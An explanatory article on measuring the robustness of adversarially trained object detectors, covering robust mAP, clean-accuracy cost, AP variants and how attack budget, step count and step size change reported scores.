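# Measuring robust mAP and the clean-accuracy cost of adversarially trained object detectors

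## What is being measured when a detector is attacked?

An object detector finds the objects in an image and gives each one a class label, such as "dog" or "bus", and a rectangle that marks its location. Self-driving cars and video surveillance systems use detectors. Someone who knows how a detector works can change an image's pixels slightly so that the detector misses objects, mislabels them or reports objects that are not there. Image classifiers, which only name what an image shows, have a similar weakness. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the detector on images altered to fool it. This makes the detector harder to fool but usually less accurate on ordinary images.

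Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual accuracy score for object detectors. Robust mAP is a detector's mAP under a stated attack, and the clean-accuracy cost is the drop in mAP on unaltered images that results from adversarial training.

### What a detector outputs

For an image $x$, a detector returns a varying number of pairs $(p_k, b_k)$, where $p_k$ lists a probability for each class and for "background", and $b_k$ gives a box's position, width and height as four numbers. The notation follows Zhang and Wang's *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), an early attempt to defend detectors against attacks.

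The model predicts far more boxes than it returns. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) starts from 8,732 "default boxes" of fixed position and shape, spread over a 300-by-300-pixel image. For each default box, the network computes a score for every class and four corrections that shift and resize the box to fit an object.

Training needs a way to tell whether a box fits. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

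$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A predicted box of exactly the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, since the two share two thirds of a box and together cover four thirds. Liu and colleagues match a default box to an object when their IoU is above 0.5, and they also give each object its best-fitting default box, however poor the fit. Two losses then tell the network how wrong it was:

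$$L_d = \frac{1}{N}\,(L_{cls} + L_{loc})$$

where $N$ is the number of matched boxes. The classification loss $L_{cls}$ is large when the network gives the right class a low probability, and for boxes that match nothing the right class is "background". The box-regression loss $L_{loc}$ grows with the error in the centre, width and height of the matched boxes.

Many of the 8,732 boxes land on the same object, so a last step, non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. It goes through the boxes of each class from highest score to lowest and discards any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. SSD first drops every box with a score below 0.01, then applies non-maximum suppression with an overlap limit of 0.45 and keeps at most 200 detections per image.

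A detector's class scores and box positions have separate losses, but the two outputs are linked. The same network layers feed both, and non-maximum suppression uses them together. Zhang and Wang found that attacking either loss alone lowered both the classification accuracy and the average IoU of the boxes. They measured this before non-maximum suppression, so the shared layers must account for at least that much of the damage.

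Those shared layers are the backbone, a feature-extracting network that engineers usually train on image classification first. Five detectors come up again and again in work on robustness, and all of them have a backbone:

- SSD is a one-stage detector, which computes classes and boxes from its default boxes in a single pass.
- YOLO is also one-stage; the original version predicted only 98 boxes per image, from a single coarse feature map.
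- Faster R-CNN is two-stage: one part of the network proposes regions that may hold an object, and another part classifies each region and refines its box.
- FCOS is a one-stage detector that dispenses with preset boxes and predicts from points instead.
- DN-DETR belongs to a family of detectors built on the Transformer architecture, which predict the objects in an image as one set.

The descriptions of FCOS and DN-DETR follow *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023), which points out that earlier defences had been tested almost only on SSD.

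### Adversarial examples and how attackers compute them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount so that a model gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes work. In a purely linear model with weights $w$, adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the input changes the output by $w^\top\eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in magnitude, the most harmful choice is $\eta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, which changes the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. The effect therefore grows with $n$ even though the limit on each input value stays the same. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 input values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the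 output.

Neural networks are not linear, of course. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to succeed, and they turned it into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y$ the correct answer and $L$ the loss. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. FGSM keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image and increase the loss. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full $\epsilon$, up or down.

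The attack's budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 is about 3% of the range (some papers write it as 8/255). Zhang and Wang judged the changes at this budget noticeable but not severe.

FGSM takes one large step in a direction that was right only at the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh each time. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the current image written out in the gradient, the update is

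$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far each pixel value moves in one step. The set $\mathcal S$ contains every perturbation within the budget, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any perturbation that exceeds the budget back into the set. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. Four steps upward bring it to 128. A fifth would bring it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign, the value can come down again. Attacks on images also clip the result to the range from 0 to 255. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps. The strength of the attack depends on the budget, the number of steps and the step size.

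PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how far short it might fall by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better. But their evidence came from classifiers of small images. A detector has two losses and often many objects to detect, so the result does not automatically apply to detectors.

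An attack on a detector replaces $L$ with the detection loss $L_d$, or with just one of its two parts. In Zhang and Wang's examples, a budget of 2 was enough to change the label on a dining table, remove the boxes around a horse and a person, and produce a false detection of a chair.

Both formulas need the gradient of the loss, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. An attack with access to them is a white-box attack. Li and colleagues use a broad definition in which the attacker also knows the architecture, training data, training procedure and intermediate features. A black-box attacker lacks this access and may, for example, build the image on a different detector and hope that it also fools the target. Robustness papers mostly report white-box results because a defence that works only while its weights are secret is weaker.

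### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote attack and defence as one problem. With the detection loss in place of the classification loss, as Li and colleagues write it, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,\{y_i,b_i\})}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_d\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\{y_i,b_i\}\big)\Big]$$

The labels $y_i$ and boxes $b_i$ describe the objects in the image, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is its largest entry in absolute value. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program attacks the current detector and then updates the detector's weights on the attacked images, so the next attack is against a slightly different detector.

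Zhang and Wang adapted this scheme to the two losses and called the result MTD. For each training image, MTD picks a random starting point within the budget and takes two separate FGSM steps from it, one that raises the classification loss and one that raises the box-regression loss. It then trains on whichever of the two resulting images has the larger total loss. They kept the steps separate because the two gradients partly conflict, so attacking the summed loss can weaken the attack on each.

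The adversarial training objective does not require clean accuracy to fall. When Goodfellow and colleagues first trained a handwritten-digit classifier on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses, its error on clean digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network, adversarial training also cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Results for object detectors have been much worse, which is why the loss of clean accuracy needs to be measured.

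### The two test beds

Most measurements use one of two public collections of annotated photographs. One is Pascal VOC, which grew out of a series of benchmarks run from 2005 to 2012 and has 20 classes, including people, vehicles, animals and household objects. Researchers usually train on "07+12", the combined training and validation images from the 2007 and 2012 editions. In *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) count 16,551 images and 40,058 objects in this set. Researchers test on the 4,952 test images from 2007. The 2012 test set is unsuitable because its annotations are not public, and an attacker needs them to compute the loss.

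COCO is larger and harder than Pascal VOC. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) looked for everyday scenes rather than tidy pictures of single objects. They proposed 91 categories and released 80. Their images hold 7.7 labelled objects on average, against 2.3 in VOC, and the objects tend to be smaller. The 2017 edition has 118,287 training images and 5,000 for evaluation. Without any attack, the 300-pixel SSD of Liu and colleagues scored 74.3 mAP on the VOC 2007 test set and 41.2 on COCO, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5, so a ten-point loss would be a larger share of its COCO score.

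### Clean mAP, robust mAP and clean cost

Average precision (AP) scores a detector on one class from 0 to 100. A detector scores high if it finds the objects of that class and ranks them above false alarms. mAP is the mean of AP over all classes.

Clean mAP is the mAP on unmodified test images. Robust mAP is the mAP on the same test images after a stated attack, scored against the original annotations on the assumption that the attack has not changed what the picture shows. Clean cost compares two detectors of the same design, one trained only on clean images (the standard detector) and one trained adversarially:

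$$\text{clean cost} = \text{clean mAP}_{\text{standard}} - \text{clean mAP}_{\text{adversarially trained}}$$

Robust mAP is meaningful only with the settings of the attack. It is an upper bound on the detector's score against the worst perturbation within the budget, since the attack may not have found that perturbation. In a white-box test, the attacker computes a new perturbation against each detector, so the input pixels differ between detectors even when the original photographs are the same.

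In one comparison, Zhang and Wang test two SSD detectors on Pascal VOC 2007, using an attack that maximises the classification loss within a budget of 8.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Robust mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SSD | 72.1 | 1.5 |
| SSD trained with MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 |

The attack reduces the standard detector's mAP almost to zero. Adversarial training with MTD raises robust mAP by 27.6 points but lowers clean mAP from 72.1 to 48.0, a loss of 24.1 points, or a third. Under attack, the MTD detector still scores well under half of the standard detector's clean mAP.

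The 29.1 is a white-box figure. When Zhang and Wang instead attacked the MTD detector with images built to fool other detectors, it scored between 49.1 and 49.5. These scores are slightly higher than its clean mAP, which is odd, but they suggest that the transferred attacks had little effect.

The comparison dates from 2019 and is not a current estimate of how much clean accuracy a detector loses when it is trained to be robust. Later sections compare it with results from stronger attacks and from other teams' attempts to train the same method.

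## Which average precision is reported, and what does it hide?

Two papers can report different robust mAP values for the same detector under the same attack because average precision has several versions. These differ mainly in how closely a predicted box must fit an object to count as correct. The choice of version matters a lot because some attacks move boxes and others remove them.

### From ranked boxes to average precision

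An evaluation program computes AP for one class at a time. For the class "dog", it gathers every dog box that the detector returned across the test set and sorts the boxes by confidence, highest first. It then marks each box true or false in that order. A box is true if its IoU with a labelled dog in the same image reaches a set threshold and no earlier box has been matched to that dog. All other boxes are false, even a well-placed second box on the same dog. When several boxes overlap an object enough, the most confident one gets the match, according to *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020), a critique of AP.

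After the first $k$ boxes, the precision $p_k$ is the share of those boxes that are true, and the recall $r_k$ is the share of labelled dogs found so far. Recall can only rise on the way down the list, while precision goes up and down. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The program first smooths the curve by replacing the precision at each point with the highest precision at that recall or beyond. This removes the wiggles, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) explains. With $r_0=0$, the result is

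$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_{k\ge 1}(r_k-r_{k-1})\,\max_{j\ge k}p_j$$

mAP gives every class the same weight, so a rare class affects it as much as a common one. Scores for rare classes are also less reliable. *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) warns that the smoothing can cause large errors when a class has few objects.

An AP of 50 can come from a detector that finds half the objects with no false alarms, or from one that finds all of them but ranks a false box ahead of each. So mAP is not the proportion of objects that the detector gets right, although *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoor attacks, describes it that way.

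### The VOC and COCO versions

Pascal VOC uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, so "mAP" in a paper on VOC normally means AP50. The 2007 edition of the benchmark approximated the area by averaging the smoothed precision at 11 recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Editions from 2010 onwards used the exact area given by the formula above, and many papers call this the all-point version.

All-point and 11-point AP usually agree to within a few points, but they can diverge when an attack leaves a detector with very few correct detections. Suppose a class has 100 objects and the attack leaves one correct box, ranked first. The all-point AP is 1 on the scale from 0 to 100. The 11-point AP is 9.1, because precision is perfect at recall 0, which counts for one eleventh of the score. A robust mAP close to zero is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which version it used.

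COCO AP averages precision over 101 recall levels and ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. COCO papers often add AP50, AP75, and separate AP values for small, medium and large objects. Small means an area below 32 by 32 pixels, and large means above 96 by 96. Many authors call the ten-threshold average "mAP", which VOC papers use to mean AP50.

### A worked example

Take a test set with one class and four objects. On clean images, the detector returns five boxes, and at an IoU threshold of 0.5 they are, in order of confidence, true, true, false, true, true. The precision after each box is 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. Smoothing lifts the 0.75 to 0.80. Each object accounts for a quarter of the recall, so

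$$\mathrm{AP}_{50}=0.25\times(1+1+0.8+0.8)=0.90$$

Suppose also that each true box has an IoU of 0.8 with its object. The true boxes then pass seven of COCO's ten thresholds and fail the other three, where AP is zero, so COCO AP is $0.7\times0.90=0.63$.

The table shows how several kinds of damage affect these scores. T and F mark true and false boxes at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Effect of the attack | Ranking | AP50 | COCO AP |
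|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | T T F T T | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Hides the last two objects | T T F | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Adds two very confident false boxes | F F T T F T T | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Adds three false boxes with low confidence | T T F T T F F F | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Moves every true box to an IoU of 0.6 | T T F T T | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The two very confident false boxes lower AP almost as much as two missing objects, although the detector still finds every object. The three false boxes at the bottom of the ranking don't lower AP, and three hundred there wouldn't either. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) states the general rule: a false box that ranks below the last correct one does not affect AP. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) demonstrates the problem on COCO images with simulated detections. The simulation gave each correct box a confidence of 100% and added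 duplicates of it at 90%, and the output still received a perfect mAP.

Confidence affects AP only through the order of the boxes. An attack that halved every confidence score would leave AP at 0.90 if the evaluation still included all the boxes, but a user who ignores boxes below a confidence of 0.5 might lose most of the detector's output.

In the last row, the attack worsens every correct box, but AP50 does not change. COCO AP falls by more than half, and AP75 drops from 0.90 to zero.

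### AP50 and attacks on box position

Something similar happens with real detectors. Li and colleagues tested an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on COCO against three attacks, each with a budget of 4. A_loc (their A_reg) maximises only the box-regression loss, A_cls maximises only the classification loss, and the class-wise attack (CWA) maximises both.

| Test images | AP50 | AP75 | COCO AP | AP, small | AP, medium | AP, large |
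|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 49.3 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 15.0 | 32.4 | 40.7 |
| A_loc | 40.5 | 17.0 | 19.7 | 9.7 | 21.3 | 27.7 |
| A_cls | 25.5 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 5.6 | 14.9 | 22.2 |
| CWA | 29.3 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 22.4 |

The localisation attack, A_loc, looks mild at AP50, where it lowers the score by 8.8 points, compared with 23.8 for A_cls. At AP75, A_loc lowers the score by 14.6 points and A_cls by 16.5, about half of the clean score in each case. A_loc must therefore reduce the IoU of many boxes to between 0.5 and 0.75.

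The strongest attack is A_cls by AP50 but CWA by AP75. This dependence on the metric affects benchmarks that summarise robustness by the worst result, such as *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), whose "Reliability Measure" is the lowest mAP across the attacks tested.

Not every detector looks vulnerable to A_loc at a stricter threshold, though. The attack lowered the AP50 of Li and colleagues' adversarially trained FCOS only from 46.6 to 44.4, and its AP75 only from 32.4 to 28.0.

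Li and colleagues focus on AP50 because they consider it the more practical metric. That is reasonable if the detector only needs to notice a pedestrian, but less so if another system relies on the exact box. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this case for detectors that predict three-dimensional boxes from laser scans. It measures errors in size, orientation and position separately, and only for objects that the detector identified correctly. Orientation was the most sensitive, and one detector made relatively few wrong predictions under an attack but had large orientation errors. A motion planner uses orientation to predict where another vehicle is heading, so the paper concludes that mAP is not enough.

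When localisation error is measured only on correctly identified objects, it can look small because the detector has missed many others. If an attack makes the detector miss the hardest objects, the easy ones remain, and their boxes may be accurate.

### Which objects it loses, and how

Detectors do worst on small objects under A_cls. Li and colleagues report a small-object AP of 5.6 for Faster R-CNN, 6.4 for FCOS and 5.3 for DN-DETR. They conclude that robustness at each object size depends on the detector's clean accuracy at that size, since the sizes that were hard to detect before the attack stayed hard after it.

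Under A_cls, the Faster R-CNN lost 63% of its clean AP on small objects, 54% on medium ones and 45% on large ones. In points, it lost less on small objects (9.4) than on large ones (18.5), because its clean AP on small objects was much lower. A_loc removed about a third of this detector's AP at every size, so the extra relative damage to small objects seems to come from attacking the classification. Li and colleagues suggest that features designed to help with small objects, such as using several image scales, stop working properly under attack.

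They used COCO's analysis tool to find out which kinds of mistakes caused the lower scores. The tool starts with the precision-recall curve at an IoU of 0.75, then stops counting one kind of error after another: loose boxes, confusion with similar classes, confusion with other classes, false boxes on the background, and finally missed objects. Each step raises the curve, and the added area indicates how much that kind of error lowered average precision. Because the tool removes errors in a fixed order, the amount it assigns to each kind depends partly on that order.

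For all three detectors, the attack mainly caused missed objects and false boxes on the background. It caused fewer confusions between classes, even though it targeted the class scores. One reason may be that "background" is a possible prediction, so pushing a box towards it hides an object. The breakdown covers only clean images and A_cls, and poorly fitting boxes would presumably make up a larger share of the errors under A_loc.

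### Points lost and share kept

Papers describe the damage from an attack either as points lost (clean mAP minus robust mAP) or as the share kept (robust mAP divided by clean mAP). *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports the share kept as the "mAP ratio". Either measure can make the worse detector look better. This table uses COCO results from Li and colleagues, and each pair of rows shows two adversarially trained detectors that share a design but have differently pre-trained backbones.

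| Detector and attack | Backbone pre-training | Clean AP50 | Robust AP50 | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, A_cls | Ordinary | 35.6 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 50% |
| FCOS, A_cls | Adversarial | 46.6 | 25.2 | 21.4 | 54% |
| DN-DETR, A_loc | Ordinary | 44.8 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 97% |
| DN-DETR, A_loc | Adversarial | 49.1 | 43.8 | 5.3 | 89% |

The FCOS with the adversarially pre-trained backbone scores higher both on clean images and under attack, but it loses more points. For DN-DETR, the share of the clean score kept under attack is also misleading. The version with the ordinary backbone keeps 97%, mostly because its clean score was lower to begin with. AP50 also hides part of the gap between the two DN-DETR versions under A_loc. They differ by 0.2 points in AP50 but by 2.3 points in AP75 (22.7 and 25.0).

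The drop in clean accuracy has the same problem. Li and colleagues' standard Faster R-CNN scored 62.2 in AP50 and 40.5 in COCO AP, while the adversarially trained version in the earlier table scored 49.3 and 29.9. The drop is 12.9 points, or 21%, by AP50 and 10.6 points, or 26%, by COCO AP. It is therefore larger by AP50 when measured in points, but larger by COCO AP when measured in per cent. Papers should print the clean scores of both the standard and the adversarially trained detector so that readers can calculate either figure.

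### Mean confidence and the number of boxes

AP summarizes the whole ranking of boxes, but a detector in use reports only those above a confidence threshold. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* mentions a video system that kept only SSD boxes with a confidence of at least 0.8. Some robustness tests therefore use a fixed threshold. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) sets it at 0.5 for conventional detectors and counts an attack as successful if the detector misses the target person.

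*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested car detectors for overhead cameras against printed patches on car roofs. A patch attack changes only a small area of the image but can change it as much as the attacker likes. It measured both AP and the detector's mean confidence on the real cars. A conventionally fine-tuned YOLOv3 had an AP of 0.95 but a mean confidence of 0.14 against a patch made specifically to defeat it. AP stayed high because the cars still ranked above nearly everything else, but at the usual confidence threshold of 0.5 the detector would have missed most of them.

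Mean confidence can be just as misleading. When Wang and colleagues trained the detector on images with blacked-out backgrounds, the mean confidence under attack was 0.59 but AP was only 0.30. The detector was confident about the cars but also about many patches of background, and mean confidence doesn't count these false boxes. With a further training phase on ordinary images, their full method reached a mean confidence of 0.62 and an AP of 0.97. The test set had only 63 images from a single street camera, so the exact values may not carry over to other scenes, but the disagreement between the measures does because it follows from their definitions.

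Another option is to count how many boxes the detector still returns under attack. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, compared that count with mAP (here AP50) on the first 1,000 COCO validation images. They attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. PGD with a budget of 8 and 10 steps reduced its mAP from 0.528 to 0.042, yet it still returned 71% as many boxes as before, nearly all of them wrong. The same attack left YOLOv3-tiny, a conventional network, with less than 1% of its boxes. Both mAP values were close to zero, so mAP alone doesn't show that EMS-YOLO was still producing plausible output while YOLOv3-tiny returned almost none. To separate these failures, Kang and Baek propose an index, the percentage of mAP lost minus the percentage of boxes lost. It was +63 for EMS-YOLO and −3.7 for YOLOv3-tiny.

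This is a single case, and it depends on the attack. Three other spiking detectors mostly lost their boxes, as conventional ones do. On EMS-YOLO itself, the index fell to +5.6 with 100 steps and to +0.4 with a stronger variant of PGD. But the example shows why a count of boxes cannot replace mAP. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (2025) uses such a count, dividing the number of boxes under attack by the number on the clean video. A ratio of zero means that every box has disappeared, and a ratio above one means that there are extra boxes. A ratio of one could mean that nothing has changed or that every box is wrong.

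### Attack success rates

The attack success rate is the most common alternative to AP. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it in a typical way, as one minus the share of objects that the detector still finds correctly. The rate is easier to interpret than AP, but it ignores false boxes.

Definitions also differ in which objects they count. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026), a study of vehicles that share sensor data, counts only objects that the detector found before the attack. This avoids crediting the attack with objects that the detector would have missed anyway. Counting individual objects also showed, as AP alone would not, that every attack removed 80 to 100% of the objects that only the other vehicles could see. The attacks differed mainly on objects that the attacked vehicle could see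 for itself.

An attack success rate that leaves out objects missed before the attack hides the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Suppose a standard detector finds 80 of 100 objects and an attack makes it miss 40 of those, while an adversarially trained detector finds 50 and the attack makes it miss 20. The success rates are 50% and 40%, so the adversarially trained detector looks more robust, but under attack it finds only 30 objects, while the standard one finds 40.

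Cao and colleagues argue that both AP and the usual success rate exaggerate how well attacks work. A patch can break one pedestrian's box into several fragments, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5, or shrink it until it covers only the upper body. The pedestrian then counts as missed, though a car would probably still brake. In their examples, mAP fell nearly to zero although no person went completely undetected. They propose a stricter measure that calls an attack on an image successful only if at least one pedestrian has no overlap with any predicted box. This suits their question, but it is strict enough to understate attacks. A pedestrian counts as detected if a predicted box touches even an elbow, and in a crowd that box may belong to someone else.

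They also trained a patch to reduce IoU alone. The IoU fell to about 0.6, but the attack did not succeed on any image. AP50 would not have dropped either, since 0.6 is above its threshold, but AP75 would have.

When the attacker wants to change an object's label, the success rate also doesn't show whether the detector still returns a box with the correct class. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors, which an attacker plants during training and later activates with a visual trigger. Among objects with a trigger, one earlier backdoor, tested on FCOS, made the detector report the attacker's chosen class for 99%. But the detector also returned a box with the correct class for 76% of these objects. The paper therefore reports this "true detection rate" alongside the success rate. It also advises against using mAP to measure disappearance, since duplicate boxes,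 poor localisation and wrong classes lower it too.

### Separate scores for finding and placing objects

*Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), lists common measures for attacks on detectors, including the drop in mAP, the reduction in correct detections, the increase in false ones and the share of objects that disappear. None of these isolates how well the remaining boxes fit. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) measures fit and confidence separately. For each real object, it selects the box of the right class with the highest IoU. One score averages the IoU of these boxes, and the other averages their confidence. An object with no such box gets zero for confidence. In the worked example, moving the boxes would lower the IoU score from 0.8 to 0.6 and leave the confidence score unchanged. Like the success rate, both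 scores ignore false boxes.

The LRP error includes false boxes as well. It applies at a given confidence threshold and adds up the localisation error of the correct boxes, the false boxes and the missed objects:

$$\mathrm{LRP}=\frac{1}{N_{TP}+N_{FP}+N_{FN}}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N_{TP}}\frac{1-\mathrm{IoU}_i}{1-\tau}+N_{FP}+N_{FN}\right)$$

Here $N_{TP}$, $N_{FP}$ and $N_{FN}$ are the numbers of true boxes, false boxes and missed objects, and $\tau$ is the IoU threshold. Zero is a perfect score and one is the worst. The usual summary is the lowest error over all confidence thresholds. With $\tau=0.5$, the clean ranking in the worked example has an error of 0.52. Hiding two objects raises it to 0.70, the two confident false boxes raise it to 0.66, and moving the boxes to an IoU of 0.6 raises it to 0.84. AP50 did not change when the boxes moved. Reporting the three terms separately would also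 show whether an attack had hidden objects, invented them or displaced their boxes.

LRP does not penalize false boxes whose confidence falls below the best threshold, so the three low-confidence false boxes leave the error at 0.52. *Probabilistic Object Detection* found the same weakness in its test with duplicates, which also got a perfect LRP score. Choosing the best threshold after the attack also favors the defender, since a real system has to fix its threshold in advance.

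AP is still a better guide than some of its substitutes. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares defences that try to locate a patch and neutralise it. Some earlier papers had judged such defences by how accurately they located the patch. NAPGuard was the most accurate, but NutNet protected the detector best despite being only average at locating patches. Zheng and colleagues instead recommend using the AP of the attacked class ("person" in their tests), which they report with the attack success rate.

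## How strong is the attack? Budget, number of steps and step size

Two papers that use the same metric can still report different robust mAP scores because their attacks differ in budget, number of steps or step size. Papers on robust detectors usually give the budget and the number of steps, but several omit the step size. In one case, changing only the step size lowered a detector's robust mAP from 41.5 to 0.7.

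### Budget

Zhang and Wang chose a budget of 8 for Pascal VOC, and later papers kept it so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. Part of the reason was image quality. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest possible pixel value with the root-mean-square size of the change (RMSE), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMSE}}$$

If every pixel value changes by the full 8, the RMSE is 8 and the PSNR is $20\log_{10}(31.9)\approx 30.1$ dB. Zhang and Wang give roughly 30 dB, following the paper that introduced RAP, an earlier attack on detectors. This is a minimum, because PGD changes some pixel values by less than the limit. Halving the budget raises this minimum by 6 dB, so the PSNR is at least 36 dB for a budget of 4 and at least 42 dB for a budget of 2.

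PSNR averages error over the whole image and is a poor guide to what a person would notice, so 30 dB is not a meaningful threshold. The budget of 8 is best understood as a convention. It makes for a serious test while leaving the picture looking like the original.

A standard detector fails at much smaller budgets. When Zhang and Wang ran PGD-20 on the classification loss, their standard SSD fell from about 72 mAP on clean images to about 4 at a budget of 2. It has almost no accuracy left to lose at 8, so the larger budget is mainly useful for comparing adversarially trained detectors with each other. Those detectors lost accuracy more gradually as the budget rose from 2 to 10, and robust mAP at a single budget doesn't show how quickly it falls.

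Li and colleagues also use a budget of 8 on VOC, but on COCO they use 4, following the common setting for attacks on ImageNet, the classification dataset on which they pre-train their backbones. Most other COCO results for adversarially trained detectors use 8, so Li and colleagues' COCO scores come from a weaker attack.

It is hard to say how much easier, because few papers report scores at several budgets. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) does so for a standard Faster R-CNN on BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes. The detector's mAP was 30.2 on clean images, 28.4 at a budget of 1, 25.4 at 2, 18.7 at 4, 4.2 at 8 and 0.2 at 16. Raising the budget from 4 to 8 lowered mAP by 14.5 points.

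That curve looks too gentle, though. At a budget of 4, the detector kept 62% of its clean mAP. Li and colleagues' standard Faster R-CNN, with the same ResNet-50 backbone, dropped from 40.5 COCO AP to 0.0 at that budget under a 20-step attack. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit used 40 steps in their main tests. The datasets and the attacked losses differ, but the gap is so wide that the first attack probably used its budget poorly. The paper reporting the curve does not give the step size, which would be the first thing to check.

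A more mundane problem is that papers use inconsistent units for the budget. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the class-wise attack in 2021, write the same budget as 8 in some places and 8/255 in others. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) lists a budget of 0.05 for FGSM and 0.03 for PGD. These values make sense only if pixel values run from 0 to 1, where they equal about 12.8 and 7.7 on the 0 to 255 scale. FGSM's budget is two thirds larger than PGD's, so comparing the two attacks in that paper would mix the effects of more steps and a smaller budget.

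Some papers limit the Euclidean length (L2 norm) of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) does this because its defence restricts how much most layers of the detector can amplify a change of a given length. One of its examples uses a length of 2 with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 270,000 values of a 300-by-300 image, this would move each value by $2/\sqrt{270{,}000}\approx 0.004$, or about one level out of 255. But the attacker may also concentrate the perturbation in a few hundred pixels, changing them by more than a per-pixel budget of one level would allow. The two kinds of budget can't be converted exactly, and robust mAP under one is a poor predictor of robust mAP under the other.

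### Number of steps

Chen and colleagues attacked the same SSD detectors with one step (FGSM) and with ten (PGD-10), both at a budget of 8. CWAT is their adversarially trained version.

| Data and loss attacked | Detector | Clean mAP | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, A_cls | Standard | 75.2 | 16.2 | 1.2 |
| VOC, A_cls | CWAT | 51.3 | 32.5 | 22.4 |
| VOC, A_loc | Standard | 75.2 | 25.0 | 4.3 |
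| VOC, A_loc | CWAT | 51.3 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
| COCO, A_cls | Standard | 45.1 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| COCO, A_cls | CWAT | 23.7 | 16.8 | 14.2 |

FGSM overstates the robustness of both detectors, but more so for the standard one. On COCO, the standard SSD is 3.5 points behind CWAT under FGSM and 11.2 points behind under PGD-10. On VOC with a ResNet-50 backbone, the standard SSD scored 42.0 under a one-step attack on the box-regression loss and the CWAT version scored 40.1. That result alone would suggest that adversarial training had made the detector slightly less robust, but ten steps on the same loss reduced the standard detector's score to 6.2.

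Ten steps may not be enough either. Lébé and colleagues run PGD for 40 steps, a number they chose so that the attack reaches its budget on every model they test. Reaching the budget is a sensible minimum, but an attack can do so and still be far from the worst perturbation within it. If each step is as large as the budget, the attack reaches it on the first step.

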